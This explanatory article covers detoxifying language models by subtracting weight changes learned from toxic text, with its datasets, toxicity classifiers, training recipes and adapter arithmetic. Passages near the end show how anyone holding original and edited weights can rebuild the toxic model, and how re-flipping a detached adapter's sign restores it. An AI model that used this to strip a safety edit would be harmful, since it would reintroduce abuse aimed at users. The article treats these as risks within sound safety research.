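# Detoxifying language models by subtracting weight changes learned from toxic text

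## What it means to subtract toxic training from a language model

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text. Models that learn from large amounts of web text sometimes write insults, slurs and other abuse, which researchers call toxic text. To reduce it, a developer can train a copy of the model on toxic text, work out how that training changed the copy's internal numbers, and subtract that change from the original's. The edited model is the same size as the original, takes no more computation to run and, if the edit works, writes toxic text less often.

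In December 2022, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, as one case of a wider scheme for adding and subtracting the changes that training makes to a model. In June 2023, Zhang, Chen and colleagues extended it to adapters, which are small trainable add-ons used instead of a full copy of the model, in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*. Each kind of adapter has its own rule for reversing the sign of the change.

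### Why models write toxic text

A language model trained to predict toxic text also learns to write it. OpenAI's GPT-2, which most of the early work used, was trained on about 8 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports that an automatic classifier rated 4.3% of these documents toxic. At least 40,000 documents in the collection had been shared on r/The_Donald, which Reddit quarantined, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which Reddit banned.

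Even a few percent of toxic text in the training data is enough to matter. When Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2 harmless opening phrases and sampled 25 continuations of each, the chance that at least one was toxic was 48%. Further training on non-toxic web text lowered that chance to 23%, while further training on toxic web text raised it to 77%. More training on clean text, the obvious remedy, therefore helps but leaves much of the toxicity in place. The experiment also showed how readily a little extra training makes a model more toxic, which is the effect the subtraction method uses.

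GPT-2 is a base model, which means its developers trained it only to continue text. Most chatbots are instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to answer requests.

### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input into a prediction. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The letter θ stands for the whole list. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the model gives a higher probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in the training text. Fine-tuning is the same process, but it starts from a model that has already been trained and uses a smaller, chosen body of text.

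Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, and the change it makes is as long a list of numbers as the model itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper form. Take one of the model's weight matrices, W₀, with d rows and k columns. A LoRA adapter leaves W₀ frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), so that an input x now produces

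W₀x + BAx

Training adjusts only A and B. The rank r can be very small. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice in GPT-3, whose matrices measure up to 12,288 on a side. A square matrix of that size holds about 151 million weights, while its rank-2 adapter holds 49,152. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins. In practice, a fixed constant also scales the product BA.

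After training, a developer can add BA to W₀ and run the result as an ordinary model. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA again recovers W₀, which makes it quick to swap one skill for another. Detoxification instead subtracts BA from the original W₀, to which it was never added.

The other adapter in this literature, (IA)³, multiplies some of the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while making a prediction, by learned vectors whose entries all start at one.

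### The toxic vector and the edit

Let θ be the original model's weights and θ_toxic the weights after training on toxic text. The model with weights θ_toxic is the toxic model. The toxic vector τ is the difference between the two, weight by weight:

τ = θ_toxic − θ

The edited model has the weights

θ_edit = θ − λτ

Here λ is the scaling coefficient, a positive number that sets how much of the toxic vector to subtract. Subtracting the vector is called negation. Ilharco and colleagues call the change that training on any one task produces a task vector, so the toxic vector is the task vector for writing toxic text.

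Suppose a model had only two weights, 0.50 and −0.20, and training on toxic text moved them to 0.58 and −0.26. Then:

- τ = (0.08, −0.06)
- with λ = 0.5, θ_edit = (0.50 − 0.04, −0.20 + 0.03) = (0.46, −0.17)
- with λ = 1, θ_edit = (0.50 − 0.08, −0.20 + 0.06) = (0.42, −0.14)

The edit lowers the first weight, which training raised, and raises the second, which training lowered. At λ = 1, the original model's weights are halfway between those of the toxic model and those of the edited one.

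GPT-2's original training left no separate record of what the model learned from toxic pages, so nobody can identify and remove that contribution directly. The vector comes from a later round of training, done deliberately on toxic text. Subtracting it from the model produced by that round would just restore the original GPT-2, including its toxic tendencies. Subtracting it from the original GPT-2 instead gives a set of weights that no training has produced. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the resulting model is less toxic or can still write a sentence, so both have to be tested by experiment.

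The procedure runs as follows:

1. Gather toxic text, typically comments that human raters have marked as toxic.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on that text, or train an adapter on it.
3. Subtract the original weights from the toxic model's weights to get τ. With a LoRA adapter this step is already done, because BA (with its scaling constant) is the change.
4. Subtract λτ from the original weights, for several values of λ.
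5. Sample text from each edited model and score its toxicity. Measure fluency too, and performance on control tasks, which are tests unrelated to toxicity that show what else the edit changed.
6. Keep the value of λ that lowers toxicity most at an acceptable cost.

### Measuring toxicity and fluency

The toxic generation rate is the share of sampled outputs that an automatic classifier scores as toxic. Ilharco and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts per model. Their main result is a fall from 4.8% to 0.8% in GPT-2 Large, or from roughly 48 toxic texts to 8.

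The 48% that Gehman and colleagues reported for harmless prompts is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. A model would reach 48% on this measure if each continuation independently had a 2.6% chance of being toxic. They also report the expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Papers on detoxification use all three measures, and figures from different measures are not comparable.

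A model that produces gibberish will rarely insult anyone, so a low toxicity score means little without a check on fluency. The usual check is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token t | the tokens before it) )

A perplexity of 16 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely ones, so lower is better. The standard test text is WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, on which the unedited GPT-2 Large scores 16.4. Ilharco and colleagues compute perplexity over a window of 1,024 tokens that moves forward 512 at a time. Because such details affect the score, the change between the original and the edited model is more informative than the absolute value. Perplexity on encyclopedia articles also does not directly measure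 arithmetic, reasoning or the ability to follow a request, which need separate control tasks.

### The datasets

Civil Comments supplies the toxic text in the original experiments. According to TensorFlow's description, it contains reader comments from about 50 English-language news sites, written between 2015 and 2017. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, published 1.8 million of these comments with ratings from crowd workers. The workers counted a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a conversation, and about 8% of the comments qualified. A comment's toxicity score is the fraction of its raters, usually up to ten, who called it toxic, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). A score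 of 0.8 therefore means that 80% of raters called the comment toxic, and does not measure how vicious it is. Toxic labels are also more common for some subjects than others. They apply to 28% of the comments that mention homosexuality, so the toxic end of the dataset, when used for training, names some groups far more often than others.

RealToxicityPrompts is a test set that Gehman and colleagues built from 100,000 sentences of web text, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens long, as a prompt for the model to continue. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic themselves. All five unmodified models that the team tested produced highly toxic text when given a harder subset of about 1,200 prompts.

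*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) covers abuse that contains no abusive words. It is a dataset of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, written by GPT-3, half of them toxic and half harmless. Just over 98% contain no slur or swearword. To make part of the dataset harder to classify, the team used a toxicity classifier during writing to steer GPT-3 toward hateful sentences that the classifier would pass and harmless ones that it would flag.

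### The classifiers and what they miss

Two classifiers do most of the scoring. Detoxify is an open model from Unitary, a content-moderation company. The Perspective API is an online service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Gehman and colleagues count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher. They also judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs themselves, and agreed with Perspective on 88% of the documents and 80% of the outputs. Perspective is therefore somewhat less reliable on machine-written text, which is what detoxification studies use it to score.

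Researchers disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability of toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real body of text. The objection is strong, because evidence that gives a text a 50% chance of being toxic in a half-toxic dataset gives it only about a 5% chance where one text in twenty is toxic. The scores can still be used to rank two models, but a rate of 4.8% does not establish that people would find 4.8% of the texts toxic.

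Both classifiers rely heavily on vocabulary. According to Detoxify's model page, Hugging Face's *toxic bert*, a comment containing swearing is likely to be classified as toxic whatever its tone. Hartmann and colleagues list similar faults in Perspective. It scores text without information about the speaker or audience, over-flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs, and misses hate that depends on background knowledge. A subtraction edit that made a model avoid swearwords but left its prejudices unchanged could therefore earn an excellent score.

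The evaluation can also be circular. Detoxify was trained on data from three public Jigsaw competitions, including the Civil Comments dataset. When a toxic vector comes from Civil Comments and Detoxify scores the edited model, both the edit and the score depend on the same raters' judgments of toxicity. A second classifier trained on different data, or human readers, would make a stronger test.

Perspective has also changed over time without notice. Hartmann and colleagues describe how rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with a later version moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Results from different years may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the models being tested. Comparing an original model with an edited one is safer, provided that the researchers scored both at about the same time.

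As of early December 2026, Perspective is due to shut down on December 31, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests from new users after February. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million existing snippets of text from 77 datasets. These scores will help with historical comparisons, but an edited model writes new text, which nobody will be able to score with Perspective from January 2027. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers whose exact version a later researcher can run again.

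## Training the toxic copy or adapter

The toxic model learns in the same way as the original did, except that its training text is toxic. Training lowers the loss, which is the logarithm of the model's perplexity on that text, so anything that makes the text easier to predict ends up in the toxic vector τ. That includes insults, but also the subjects people were arguing about, the length of their comments and their punctuation. Subtracting τ reverses all of this together, so the training choices matter mainly because they affect how much of τ is toxicity.

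### What each dataset teaches

Ilharco et al. and Zhang et al. both trained on comments from the Civil Comments dataset with a toxicity score above 0.8. If ten people rated a comment, at least nine must have called it toxic for it to qualify. Zhang et al. count 32,464 such comments, which is less than 2% of the dataset and under a quarter of the comments usually classed as toxic.

Raters reach such strong agreement most easily on open insults. A veiled remark that half the raters miss scores 0.5 and stays out of the training set. The resulting vector therefore mostly captures name-calling and abuse of the kind found under news articles. A lower threshold would supply more text, some of it subtler, but would also include comments that many raters thought acceptable.

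In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) trained two toxic models from Meta's base model LLaMA-2-7B, one on RealToxicityPrompts and the other on ToxiGen. They kept only examples with a toxicity score above 0.5 or a toxic label, depending on the dataset. The text in RealToxicityPrompts that Perspective scores as highly toxic contains a lot of swearing and overt abuse, while the toxic half of ToxiGen contains implied hate, mostly without slurs or swearwords.

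The Civil Comments recipes compute the loss on the whole comment. For LLaMA-2-7B, Damirchi and colleagues joined each prompt to its continuation and computed the loss only on the continuation. Their toxic models therefore learned to continue prompts in a toxic way, but not to write the prompts. Instruction-tuned models need data in a different form, so Zhang and colleagues paired toxic comments with invented instructions when detoxifying Alpaca-LoRA.

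A vector learned from one kind of toxic text may do little to reduce another kind of toxicity. Ilharco and colleagues found that Civil Comments vectors lower GPT-2's toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, but overt abuse dominates both datasets. Damirchi and colleagues give one toxicity figure per benchmark and separate control results for each vector, which suggests that they tested each vector only on the benchmark it came from. None of these experiments measured whether a vector trained on Civil Comments reduces implied hate.

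### The published recipes

The three main training settings are the learning rate, which scales each update to the weights; the number of epochs, or passes through the training text; and the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each update. Ilharco and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used the same settings for full fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues added settings for LoRA and (IA)³, and Damirchi and colleagues used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the size of each column of a weight matrix separately from its direction.

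| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | (IA)³ | DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 Large | LLaMA-2-7B |
| Toxic text | Civil Comments above 0.8 | Civil Comments above 0.8 | Civil Comments above 0.8 | RealToxicityPrompts or ToxiGen |
| Learning rate | 1e-5 | 5e-4 | 5e-4 | 2e-4 |
| Epochs | 5 | 10 | 10 | 7 or 15 |
| Batch size | 32 | 96 | 96 | 256 |
| Rank | none | 8 | none | 256 |
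| Numbers trained (approximate) | 774 million | 1.5 million | 280,000 | 640 million |

The last row follows from the models' dimensions and each adapter's placement. Zhang and colleagues attached LoRA only to the query and value matrices of the attention layers, which control which earlier tokens the model draws on. Damirchi and colleagues attached theirs to every linear layer, at 32 times the rank. Their adapter has nearly as many parameters as GPT-2 Large and almost a tenth as many as LLaMA-2-7B, so it has little in common with the small LoRA module beyond the underlying math.

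If each comment counts as one example, full fine-tuning makes about 5,070 updates and LoRA about 3,380. LoRA makes twice as many passes through the comments, in larger batches and at a learning rate 50 times higher. The higher rate is normal for adapters because they have few parameters to adjust and one of LoRA's two matrices starts at zero.

All the GPT-2 recipes produced a much more toxic model. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts from each and counted those that Detoxify scored above 0.8:

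| Model | Toxic generation rate | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 5.8% | 16.44 |
| Toxic model, full fine-tuning | 50.2% | 16.46 |
| Toxic model, LoRA | 34.3% | 17.00 |
| Toxic model, (IA)³ | 20.5% | 17.33 |

Methods that trained more parameters produced more toxic models. This suggests that the number of trained parameters matters, but the learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of epochs also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

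Ilharco and colleagues used the same recipe for full fine-tuning and report a toxic generation rate of 57% for GPT-2 Large. The gap of nearly seven points is about three times what sampling error alone would typically produce. A different cut-off on the classifier's score or ordinary variation between training runs could explain it. By either figure, the model still wrote non-toxic text around half the time after five passes through only toxic comments.

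A less toxic copy can give a more useful vector when the copies are trained by different methods. Zhang and colleagues' LoRA model was less toxic than their fully fine-tuned one, yet subtracting its weight change removed more toxicity. On image tasks, however, Ilharco and colleagues found that larger gains from fine-tuning went with larger drops in performance after subtraction.

Damage to fluency is also worth checking before subtraction. In Ilharco and colleagues' experiments, toxic training raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 16.4 to 16.6 in GPT-2 Large, but from 18.5 to 20.2 in GPT-2 Medium and from 25.2 to 28.1 in GPT-2 Small. The smaller models' toxic vectors therefore contain a good deal of change that affects ordinary prose.

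### Learning rate, random seeds and training length

Ilharco and colleagues tested how these choices affect a task vector, but only on image models, and only when adding vectors. They trained copies of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures to written descriptions, on two tasks: recognising handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and classifying satellite photographs (EuroSAT). They then added the two task vectors to the original model and measured its accuracy on both tasks.

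Higher learning rates lowered the accuracy of the individual fine-tuned models, and lowered the accuracy of the combined model faster. Ilharco and colleagues recommend more caution with the learning rate when training a model to make a task vector than in ordinary fine-tuning. For detoxification, this is a reason to choose the rate by testing the edited model, since a rate that gives the toxic model a low loss could still produce a poor vector.

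The random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training such as the order of the examples, made little difference. The team trained five models on each task, changing only the seed, and all 25 pairs of the resulting vectors gave similar accuracies. The team says language models might vary more.

The finding on training length could save the most work. To compare an early vector a with the final vector b, Ilharco and colleagues used cosine similarity,

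cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Vectors from partway through training quickly approached the direction of the final one. The accuracy of the combined model levelled off after a few hundred steps, while a standard run in these experiments lasted 2,000.

The vector's direction matters more than its length because the scaling coefficient λ adjusts the length. A vector taken early in training that points the right way but is too short needs only a larger λ. If early vectors also point the right way for toxic text, a few hundred of the 5,070 updates would be enough, and most of the five epochs would be unnecessary. This is still a guess, because the GPT-2 recipes use full-length runs. Later epochs on a small set of comments could also teach the model those particular comments as well as toxicity in general. Saving the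 toxic model every few hundred steps and testing a vector from each copy would show whether a shorter run is enough, with little extra compute.

### Merging several toxic vectors

The vector from a single training run partly reflects chance details of that run. Comparing vectors from several runs on the same text can help separate those details from what the model learned from the task.

Kim, Han and Choe (2024), in *NegMerge*, start from the observation that forgetting by subtraction depends heavily on the training settings. With CLIP, accuracy on a task they wanted the model to forget varied by up to 15 percentage points with the settings used in fine-tuning. The usual response is to train many copies, test them all and discard all but the best. NegMerge uses every copy. It compares the vectors entry by entry, keeps an entry only where all of them have the same sign, averages what it keeps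 and sets the rest to zero:

τ_merged = (1/n) · Σ τₖ ⊙ m

Here n is the number of vectors, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and m is 1 where all n signs agree and 0 elsewhere. Suppose three runs change one weight by 0.08, 0.05 and 0.06, and another by −0.03, 0.02 and −0.04. The merged vector has 0.063 for the first weight and 0 for the second.

Every run trained the model on the same task, whatever its settings, so weight changes that serve the task should have the same sign across runs. A change that flips sign between runs more likely came from the settings.

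Kim and colleagues tested this on eight image tasks with three sizes of CLIP, choosing λ so that each edited model kept at least 95% of its original accuracy on a general image test. Lower accuracy on the target tasks means better forgetting:

| Vector subtracted | Smallest CLIP model | Largest CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Best single run | 23.6% | 19.2% |
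| Plain average of all runs | 22.5% | 18.1% |
| NegMerge | 20.8% | 17.3% |

NegMerge improves modestly on the best single run, and plain averaging achieves part of that gain. With the largest CLIP model, the plain average beat NegMerge on five of the eight tasks, mostly by a point or less. NegMerge's better overall figure comes mainly from two scene-recognition tasks.

In an ablation on the smallest model, accuracy on the car task was originally 59.6%. Subtracting only the entries whose signs agreed lowered it to 27.4%, and subtracting only those whose signs conflicted lowered it to 40.2%. The agreeing entries work better, but the conflicting ones still removed almost 20 points, so NegMerge loses some useful signal by discarding them.

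Merging 30 runs produces a vector that changes only 5–10% of the model's weights. The figure is this low partly because Kim and colleagues froze the attention layers during training, which left almost half the entries at zero before merging. Merging keeps the changes to between a tenth and a fifth of the weights that training changed.

Merging also reduces the number of evaluations needed to choose λ. Testing 20 values of λ for each of 30 vectors takes 600 evaluations, while testing them for a single merged vector takes 20. A developer still has to train all 30 copies, so this only helps those who would have trained them anyway while looking for good settings.

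Kim and colleagues tested NegMerge only on image models, namely CLIP and three kinds of image classifier. They expect it to extend to language models because many use the same transformer design. That is plausible, but their most successful pool of runs varied how strongly the training images were distorted, which has no direct counterpart in text. A pool that varied the learning rate and two other general settings is a closer guide to language models, and in that pool NegMerge beat the best single run by about one point. A 2024 conference paper, *Decoupling Noise and Toxic Parameters for Language Model Detoxification by Task Vector Merging*, applies merging to toxic vectors in language models.

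LoRA adapters need extra care in merging. Flipping the sign of both B and A leaves the product BA unchanged, so two adapters can make the same edit with opposite signs throughout. A developer has to multiply out BA for each run before comparing signs, and the merged result will generally no longer fit into two thin matrices. Averaging the A and B matrices separately causes a different problem:

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

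The last two terms mix one run's B with the other's A and correspond to nothing either run learned. Zhang and colleagues combined adapters this way for other tasks and found that adapters with different random starting values merged slightly worse than adapters with the same ones, but performance did not collapse.

### Removing what toxic training shares with other training

Merging runs on the same toxic text can't remove what the runs share, such as the style of a news-site comment. Damirchi and colleagues address this by comparing the toxic vector with vectors from unrelated training. They collected other fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2-7B from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Some were trained on physics problems, clinical notes or questions about the Roman Empire, and others on general instructions and dialogue. Whatever the toxic vector shares with these vectors is probably a general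 effect of fine-tuning and should stay in the model.

For each weight matrix, the procedure is:

1. Take the toxic change W₁ and another model's change W₂, and factor each by singular value decomposition, Wᵢ = UᵢΣᵢVᵢᵀ. The columns of Uᵢ are the output directions that the change affects.
2. Form the projections P₁ = U₁U₁ᵀ and P₂ = U₂U₂ᵀ. Each leaves its own change's directions alone and removes everything perpendicular to them.
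3. Multiply them. A direction that both changes share passes through P₁P₂ untouched, with an eigenvalue of 1. A direction that belongs to only one of them shrinks toward 0.
4. Treat the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 0.85 as shared, and let P_shared be the projection onto them.
5. Keep the rest of the toxic change, W_unique = W₁ − P_shared W₁, and repeat with the next model.

The eigenvalues are squared cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions, so with a threshold of 0.85, directions within about 23 degrees of each other count as shared. The developer then subtracts λW_unique instead of the full toxic change.

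A larger pool of comparison models worked better. The full pool gave the best balance between lower toxicity and stable accuracy on control tasks. When the pool held only two chat models, that accuracy fell most steeply as λ increased. This fits the idea that a raw toxic vector encodes much besides toxicity.

However, the algebra separates shared from unique directions only if each change affects a limited set of them. Full fine-tuning usually alters a matrix in every direction, at least slightly. For a square matrix, P₂ is then the identity, and the whole toxic change counts as shared. Someone using a fully fine-tuned model for comparison would first have to discard the weakest directions of its weight change. Damirchi and colleagues say the 0.85 threshold is their only setting, so it is unclear how they dealt with this.

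### The burden of keeping a toxic model

A toxic vector works only on the model it came from or a closely related one. Subtraction pairs weights one by one, so a vector from GPT-2 Large can't be subtracted from GPT-2 Medium, which has fewer weights in differently sized matrices. Even models with the same architecture can have unrelated weights if their developers trained them from different starting points. Ilharco and colleagues used only models with the same pre-trained starting point in all their experiments. A developer with five base models therefore needs five toxic models, and has to train new ones when the base models change.

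For small models, training takes little compute and storage. Zhang and colleagues ran their GPT-2 experiments on four A100 graphics processors, and a rank-8 adapter for GPT-2 Large takes about six megabytes to store. A file that small is easy to copy, and it turns an ordinary model into one that writes abuse in a third of its samples. Leaking a model trained on ToxiGen is arguably worse, because the hateful statements in ToxiGen contain few of the words that filters flag.

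Deleting the toxic model after the edit doesn't fully solve the problem. Anyone who has both the original weights and the edited weights can compute

2θ − θ_edit = θ + λτ

A company that publishes a detoxified version of an openly available model also reveals the toxic vector, because anyone can subtract the detoxified weights from the original weights. Adding this difference to the original model reproduces the toxic model, apart from rounding, if the developer subtracted the vector at λ = 1. If λ was smaller, the result is a milder version, which the person can strengthen by scaling up the difference. The harm is limited while the training text is public, because the same person could download Civil Comments and train a toxic model directly. It is more serious if the developer used private data, such as abuse reports from its own users.

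*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) proposes replacing the toxic model with steering vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that strengthen a trait when added while the model runs. The method converts such a direction into a weight change that a developer can subtract like any other task vector, so there is no need to fine-tune or store a toxic copy. If the edited weights are published, anyone who has the original weights can still recover the vector by subtracting one set from the other.

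## Subtracting the weight change, in full weights and in adapters

Once the toxic model exists, the subtraction needs no data or further training. The arithmetic is simple for full weights. Adapters need more care, because reversing the sign of every number in an adapter either changes nothing or breaks the model.

### Full weights

A model file holds named tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as a layer's weight matrix W. A short program loads the original and the toxic model, goes through the names one by one and computes

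W_edit = W − λ(W_toxic − W) = (1 + λ)W − λW_toxic

Ilharco and colleagues describe subtracting the weight change as extrapolation, because it continues the straight line from the toxic model through the original. The edited file has the same tensors in the same shapes as the original, so the model takes no more compute or memory to run.

A mismatched architecture usually stops the program with an error, but a wrong starting checkpoint gives no warning. Suppose a developer trained the toxic model from one release, θ, but runs the subtraction on a later release, θ′, with the same architecture. The program then computes

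θ′ − λ(θ_toxic − θ′) = θ′ − λτ + λ(θ′ − θ)

The last term exaggerates every difference between the two releases. If the later release had much more training, that term can be far larger than the toxic vector.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score the next token, and that matrix can appear in the list of tensors under two names. A program that edits tensors in place may then subtract from it twice without raising an error.

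Rounding can also erase small weight changes. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values around 0.1 are about 0.0005 apart. A change of 0.0002 to such a weight is lost when the model is saved, and fine-tuning at a low learning rate makes many changes of that size. It is safer to subtract in 32-bit precision and to test the model again after any conversion to a smaller format.

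### LoRA

With its scaling constant written out, a LoRA adapter's change to a weight matrix is

ΔW = (α/r)BA

where r is the rank and α (alpha) is a constant that the developer sets before training. The factor α/r comes from Hu and colleagues; a later variant, rank-stabilised LoRA, uses α/√r. With r = 8 and α = 16 the factor is 2, so someone who multiplies B by A and forgets it will subtract only half of the toxic vector.

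Negation has to turn ΔW into −ΔW. Reversing the sign of both matrices fails, because the two minus signs cancel:

(−B)(−A) = BA

Reversing the sign of just one adapter matrix negates the weight change, since (−B)A = −BA. Either matrix would work, and Zhang and colleagues chose B. They also tested reversing both signs on GPT-2 Large. This leaves the product BA unchanged, so it gives back the toxic model, with the same 34.3% of outputs toxic and the same perplexity of 17.00. With only B reversed, 0.1% of outputs were toxic.

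The scaling coefficient λ should also multiply only one of the two matrices. Putting it on both gives (−λB)(λA) = −λ²BA, so λ = 0.5 subtracts a quarter of the toxic vector instead of half. Zhang and colleagues write λ in front of the whole adapter, which has this effect if a programmer reads it as multiplying every adapter parameter by λ. It made no difference to their LoRA result on GPT-2, where λ was 1.

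This example shows the calculation for a 2 × 2 matrix W₀ and a rank-1 adapter, where B is the column (0.2, −0.1), A is the row (0.5, 1.0) and α is 2. Each entry of BA is an entry of B times an entry of A, so the top row of BA is 0.10 and 0.20. Multiplying by α/r = 2 gives 0.20 and 0.40. The last column of the table is the output for the input (1, 1).

| | Top row | Bottom row | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
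| Original matrix W₀ | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.80 | 1.50, 1.10 |
| Toxic change ΔW | 0.20, 0.40 | −0.10, −0.20 | 0.60, −0.30 |
| Toxic matrix W₀ + ΔW | 1.20, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.60 | 2.10, 0.80 |
| Edited matrix, λ = 0.5 | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.35, 0.90 | 1.20, 1.25 |

The toxic adapter raises the first output by 0.6, and the edit lowers it by 0.3. This exact reversal holds for one layer with a fixed input. In a whole model, the later layers receive altered inputs, so the change in the final output does not simply reverse.

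Reversing B is enough only if BA is the whole of what toxic training changed, and several common options break that condition:

- LoRA software can train a layer's bias terms (constants added to its output) along with the adapter. The documentation of MindNLP, a language-model library, warns that switching the adapter off then no longer restores the base model. Reversing B would leave the toxic biases in place.
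- Some starting schemes alter the frozen matrix. PiSSA moves the largest components of W₀ into B and A before training begins. Reversing B at λ = 1 would then subtract those components from the model twice over.
- DoRA also trains the size of each column, which reversing B leaves unchanged.

In all three cases the safe route is to merge the toxic adapter into its model, which gives θ_toxic, and then subtract full weights.

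### (IA)³

Let h be a vector of activations and l the learned vector by which an (IA)³ adapter multiplies it. The adapter's change is the difference from plain h:

l ⊙ h = h + (l − 1) ⊙ h

Negation reverses the second term, which gives h − (l − 1) ⊙ h = (2 − l) ⊙ h. The negated vector is therefore

l_neg = 2 − l

or, with a scaling coefficient, l_neg = 1 − λ(l − 1). An entry of 1.2 becomes 0.8 at λ = 1 and 0.88 at λ = 0.6.

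This is the same edit as θ − λτ in a different notation. One of the (IA)³ vectors, l, rescales the attention keys. Multiplying entry i of a key by lᵢ is the same as multiplying row i of the weight matrix that produces the keys by lᵢ, along with entry i of the bias if there is one. The toxic change to the row is therefore (lᵢ − 1) times the original row, and subtracting λ times that change leaves the original row multiplied by 1 − λ(lᵢ − 1).

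Plain sign reversal would turn 1.2 into −1.2 and flip nearly every activation that the adapter touches. Zhang and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Large, whose original perplexity was 16.44:

| Rule | λ | Toxic generation rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation around 1 | 0.6 | 0.9% | 16.92 |
| Plain sign reversal | 1 | 8.7% | 844 |
| Plain sign reversal | 0.6 | 0% | 59,100 |
| Plain sign reversal | 0.1 | 0% | 3 billion |

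Plain reversal did more damage as λ got smaller, even though a smaller λ is meant to make the edit weaker. This is probably because the multiplier −λl shrinks toward 0 and erases the activations, while the correct multiplier approaches 1. The two toxicity rates of 0% come from models that can no longer write.

### Merging the negated adapter or keeping it removable

A developer can add the negated change to W₀ and save the result as an ordinary model, or store the negated adapter as a separate file and load it alongside the original model.

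Keeping the adapter in a separate file makes it easier to choose λ, since trying a new value means rescaling one small matrix per layer instead of rewriting the whole model. A single copy of the original model can also produce both edited and unedited output. However, the separate adapter adds a little computation for every token, and anyone who has the files can leave it out. They can also reverse the sign of B again, which restores the toxic adapter, at reduced strength if λ was below 1.

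Merging removes the extra computation and gives a model that runs in software without adapter support. It is usually better for a model that other people will run, although it doesn't hide the toxic vector from someone with the original weights. Each new merge should start from a saved copy of W₀, because adding the old change back and subtracting a new one accumulates rounding errors.

### Combining two adapters

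Many instruction-tuned models consist of a base model and a LoRA adapter trained on instructions. Detoxifying one of these means combining two adapters, B₁A₁ trained on instructions and B₂A₂ trained on toxic text. (These products omit the factor α/r for brevity.) The right formula depends on where the toxic adapter's training started.

To detoxify Alpaca-LoRA, Zhang and colleagues took the instruction adapter and continued training it on toxic replies. The toxic change is then the difference between the two adapters, and the edited adapter is

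B₁A₁ − λ(B₂A₂ − B₁A₁) = (1 + λ)B₁A₁ − λB₂A₂

*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead trained the toxic adapter separately, on the base model LLaMA-7B. That adapter does not include the instruction adapter, so direct subtraction is just B₁A₁ − λB₂A₂.

They object that direct subtraction also removes general writing ability, because a toxic reply still has to be coherent. Their alternative treats each row of the weight change separately. Let p be a row of the instruction adapter's change and q the matching toxic row. They take the direction halfway between p and q to be general ability, remove the part of q that lies along it, and subtract λ times the remainder from p. The remainder works out to ½(q − (|q|/|p|)p), where |p| and |q| are the lengths of the rows, so the new row is

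p′ = (1 + λ|q| / 2|p|) p − (λ/2) q

When the two rows are equally long, this is the formula for Alpaca-LoRA with λ/2 in place of λ. The method strengthens the instruction adapter and subtracts half as much of the toxic one as direct subtraction would at the same λ, so the λ values of the two methods are not comparable. This happens even when the rows are perpendicular and have nothing in common, because there is still a direction halfway between them. Any benefit may therefore come from the stronger instruction adapter and not from separating the skills.

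### Factors or products

The formulas above combine the products BA. Adapter software often combines the B matrices and the A matrices separately, then multiplies the results, which gives a different answer. For example, suppose each matrix is a single number, with B₁ = 1 and A₁ = 1. Toxic training moves them to B₂ = 1.2 and A₂ = 1.1, and λ is 0.5. The original product is 1 and the toxic product is 1.32, so the edited product should be below 1.

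| Rule | Edited B | Edited A | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the products | – | – | 0.84 |
| Subtract each factor | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| Subtract the Bs, add the As | 0.90 | 2.05 | 1.845 |

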